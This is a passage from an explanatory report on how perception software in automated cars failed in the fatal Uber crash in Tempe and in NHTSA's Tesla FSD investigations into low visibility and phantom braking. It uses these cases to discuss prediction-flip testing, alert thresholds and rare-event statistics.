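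| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | no |
| 1.5 | other | stationary | partly |
| 1.2 | bicycle | along the car's own lane | fully |

The label changed at least seven times in 4.4 seconds and was never "pedestrian".

### How a new label erased her path

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its tracking history, the list of places where the sensors had already found it. The label supplied a goal. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of travelling along that lane. When the label changed, the software ignored the tracking history and treated the object as new.

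For example, a hypothetical person crossing a road at 1.4 metres per second moves 0.7 metres between two sightings half a second apart. From these two positions, a tracker can predict that she will move another 2.8 metres in the next two seconds, about two thirds of the width of a lane on that road. With only the latest position, it cannot estimate her speed or direction to make this prediction.

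Objects labelled "other" had no goal either. The software treated them as stationary, and as obstacles only if they were already directly in the car's way.

Lost history explains why the software so often predicted that the woman would stay where she was, but not why it predicted at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds that she would travel along the left lane. At those times, the label had just stayed the same long enough for some history to build up, and the software gave her the path of a vehicle or a bicycle. A wrong label was therefore harmful even while it was steady. The correct label would have helped only partly, because the software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the measured movement of someone it had continuously labelled "pedestrian".

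The label and predicted path were steady during the most important period, when the car had to start braking. The software limited braking to 7 m/s², and braking could increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Under these limits, a car at that speed needs about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking roughly 2.2 seconds before the impact to stop in time. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before the impact, the label stayed "bicycle" and the predicted path stayed the left lane, so a flip count for that second would be zero.

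At 1.5 seconds before the impact, the software planned to steer to the right around the object. At 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. Uber had designed it to then hold back braking for one second, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, because the company worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. It was not designed to brake hard if braking could only make a collision less severe. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

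The delay made things worse, but little time was left by then. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was 22 metres away when the delay began. If it had started braking at once, within its own braking limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. With the faster build-up of braking that Uber allowed after the crash (20 m/s² per second), it would have hit her at about 23 mph, provided she was still in the way.

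### What the board blamed

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

The NTSB also listed contributing factors. Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators poorly and did too little about complacency, the loss of attention from watching a machine that usually works. The NTSB attributed all three failures to a poor safety culture. The other factors were that the woman was crossing outside a crosswalk, with a blood methamphetamine level that strongly suggested impairment, and that Arizona's transport department had not adequately overseen automated vehicle testing.

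Uber had also removed two safeguards. It had reduced the crew from two operators to one in autumn 2017, and the Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance somewhat.

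The unstable label was therefore one of many problems that led to the crash. The board did not name it as the probable cause, but found that Uber had failed to manage the risk from software that could not classify the woman correctly or predict her path.

### What a flip count would have shown in Tempe

Brightening or blurring the camera pictures would have revealed little about this crash. The labels in the timeline came from radar and lidar, and the woman becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the road at the same hour found that people could see considerably more than a second camera's video showed.

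Counting label changes from one moment to the next, much as ImageNet-P does for most of its sequences, would have been more useful, and Uber had plenty of data for it. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. An object whose label changed seven times in under five seconds would have stood out in that count.

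But the tester would have had to match the objects by position, because Uber's software treated a relabelled object as new. A count based on the software's list of objects could have recorded one woman with seven label changes as several short-lived objects with no label changes.

The result of a flip test also depends on which output the tester compares. For the first four seconds after detection, the software repeatedly changed the object's label but kept predicting that the object would not be in the car's way, which was the prediction that mattered for braking. That prediction was consistently wrong, like those of the networks that keep misreading the same retinal scan. The software would have failed a flip test on its labels but passed one on its braking decision.

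Neither count measures how a flip affects the rest of the system. An engineer could test this by replaying a recorded crossing, forcing the label to change at chosen moments, and comparing the predicted paths with and without the changes. In Uber's software, many of these changes would have reset the predicted path to "stationary".

Uber's new software keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and it treats crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran a September 2018 version on the sensor data from the crash. Uber reported that this version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before it. The version contained other changes too, so the result does not show how much the preserved history contributed.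 The test also replayed a crash that the engineers already knew about.

### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that uses only cameras to detect the road and what is on it, and the driver has to supervise it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2024 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), after receiving reports of four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, the Tesla killed a pedestrian.

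On 18 March 2026, the agency raised the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed technical stage. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million. The list had grown to nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. NHTSA planned to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

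The investigation centres on what NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver in time. Tesla introduced it in mid-2021, when the company began to drop radar from its cars. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

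Tesla's answers to the agency also revealed more crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it. NHTSA does not say how many crashes were of each kind.

Nine crashes do not give a failure rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often FSD drives through fog or glare without trouble. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The count may also include crashes in which the driver was in control at the end, because NHTSA's definition of a relevant crash covers any in which FSD was on at some point in the last 15 seconds.

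### Tesla's answer and the state of the case

Tesla began work on an update to the degradation software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. This is a weaker claim than that it would have prevented them, and it implies no effect on the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency is concerned about both the original and updated versions.

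Tesla also announced a "direct photon-counting" capability in April 2025 and said it eliminates the degradation that glare causes. NHTSA notes this in a second March 2026 document, which has the same title and closes the first stage. Tesla's claim does not cover fog or dust, where much of the light from a distant car never reaches the camera.

Tesla also relies on the driver as a safeguard. It states that FSD requires an attentive driver ready to intervene, as FOX 13 Seattle reports from Reuters in *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. Its public messages have been less cautious. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, lists a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that it "can operate in all conditions". For each such statement, the agency asked whether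 it matches what the system can do.

Much of the letter concerns thresholds. NHTSA asks at what confidence value the software alerts the driver, how often the software is right and wrong at its threshold, and whether Tesla has changed that threshold. It also asks why a 2024 change turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The alert's design matters because even a correct detection helps little if the driver doesn't notice the alert.

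NHTSA asked for answers by 12 August 2026. In October, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, 2026) described the engineering analysis as still under way, and by early December the agency had neither closed it nor announced a recall. According to Electrek, NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027. An engineering analysis is usually the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall.

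### Flips that never happen

The two kinds of failure that NHTSA describes produce different flip counts. When FSD loses track of a car ahead, the output flips once, from detected to missed. When FSD never detects the car, the output doesn't flip, so the more complete failure gets the better score.

A test with artificial fog can catch both, because the tester can compare the foggy copy with the clear original. If the detector finds the car in the original but misses it in the foggy copy, its prediction has flipped. The real drive into a dust cloud has no clear copy for comparison. Artificial fog is also a doubtful substitute for real fog, as the street-scene tests by Agnihotri and colleagues showed.

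Another sensor could supply the missing reference. In a car with both radar and cameras, engineers could count how often the radar detects a vehicle ahead that the camera software does not. This count needs no labelled pictures and would reveal cars that the camera software missed entirely, as long as the radar was correct.

A low flip rate would be a fault in the degradation warning itself, which should change from "clear" to "degraded" as visibility falls, early enough for the driver to respond. As an invented example, suppose a car drives at 65 mph into fog that thickens by 10% of the maximum strength every second. The detector loses the car ahead at 50%, and the warning comes on at 60%. The driver then learns of the problem one second, or 29 metres, after the detector has failed. If the warning came on at 20%, the driver would have three seconds' notice, but there is a trade-off, as with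 any decision threshold, because the warning would also sound in light mist that the detector handles well.

Testing the detector alone gives the 50% figure, and testing the warning alone gives the 60% figure. An engineer has to run both on the same thickening fog to see that the detector fails before the warning comes on.

### Braking for nothing

Tesla drivers have also complained about the opposite error, braking for no apparent reason, which they call phantom braking. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), into 354 complaints that 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars had done this at highway speed with driver assistance switched on. Some drivers said it happened repeatedly in a single drive.

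NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 cars and counts 25,900 reports after removing duplicates, about one for every 27 cars. A typical complaint described a loss of 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Many drivers mentioned sunny weather and shadows on the road, and saw no vehicle ahead that could have caused the braking. Most overrode the braking with the accelerator. The agency closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla.

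NHTSA identified no collisions, which is plausible for the typical case. If a car loses 15 mph over two seconds and the driver behind does not react in that time, the gap shrinks by about 7 metres. At 65 mph, a driver who keeps a two-second distance has 58 metres, though a tailgater would have far less.

The agency cited the low demonstrated hazard as a reason for closing the case, but said that closing it was not a finding that no safety defect exists. Reports had also become rare, with 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. The number of complaints to the agency is only a rough guide to the number of incidents, because complaints rose around the time of a recall, the opening of the investigation and press reports.

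Some of Tesla's data was consistent with the change from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. The same change led Tesla to develop the degradation software in the low-visibility case. Radar can confirm that the road behind a shadow is empty and detect a car that glare hides from a camera. NHTSA does not conclude that dropping radar caused either problem, but in its July letter it asks Tesla for everything connected with an internal document called "Radar Saves Us".

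A flip count should detect phantom braking more easily than the other failures in these investigations, because a false obstacle that appears and vanishes within a few seconds changes the prediction twice on an otherwise empty road. Brightening whole pictures would be a poor way to trigger phantom braking, since a shadow darkens only part of the road and creates an edge. Pictures of empty roads with artificial shadows would be closer to what the drivers described.

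Such events are hard to test for because they are rare. If a car brakes for nothing once in ten hours and its camera takes 30 pictures a second, the event starts in about one frame in a million. A tester who sees no false obstacles in 10,000 separate pictures can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow about one event every two minutes. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million independent pictures with no false obstacles. Recorded driving is a more realistic source of those pictures than altered photographs.

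It is unknown whether the decline in phantom braking came with more missed obstacles. Three days after closing the case, NHTSA asked Tesla to list every update since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and to state how the rate of missed detections changed with each one.
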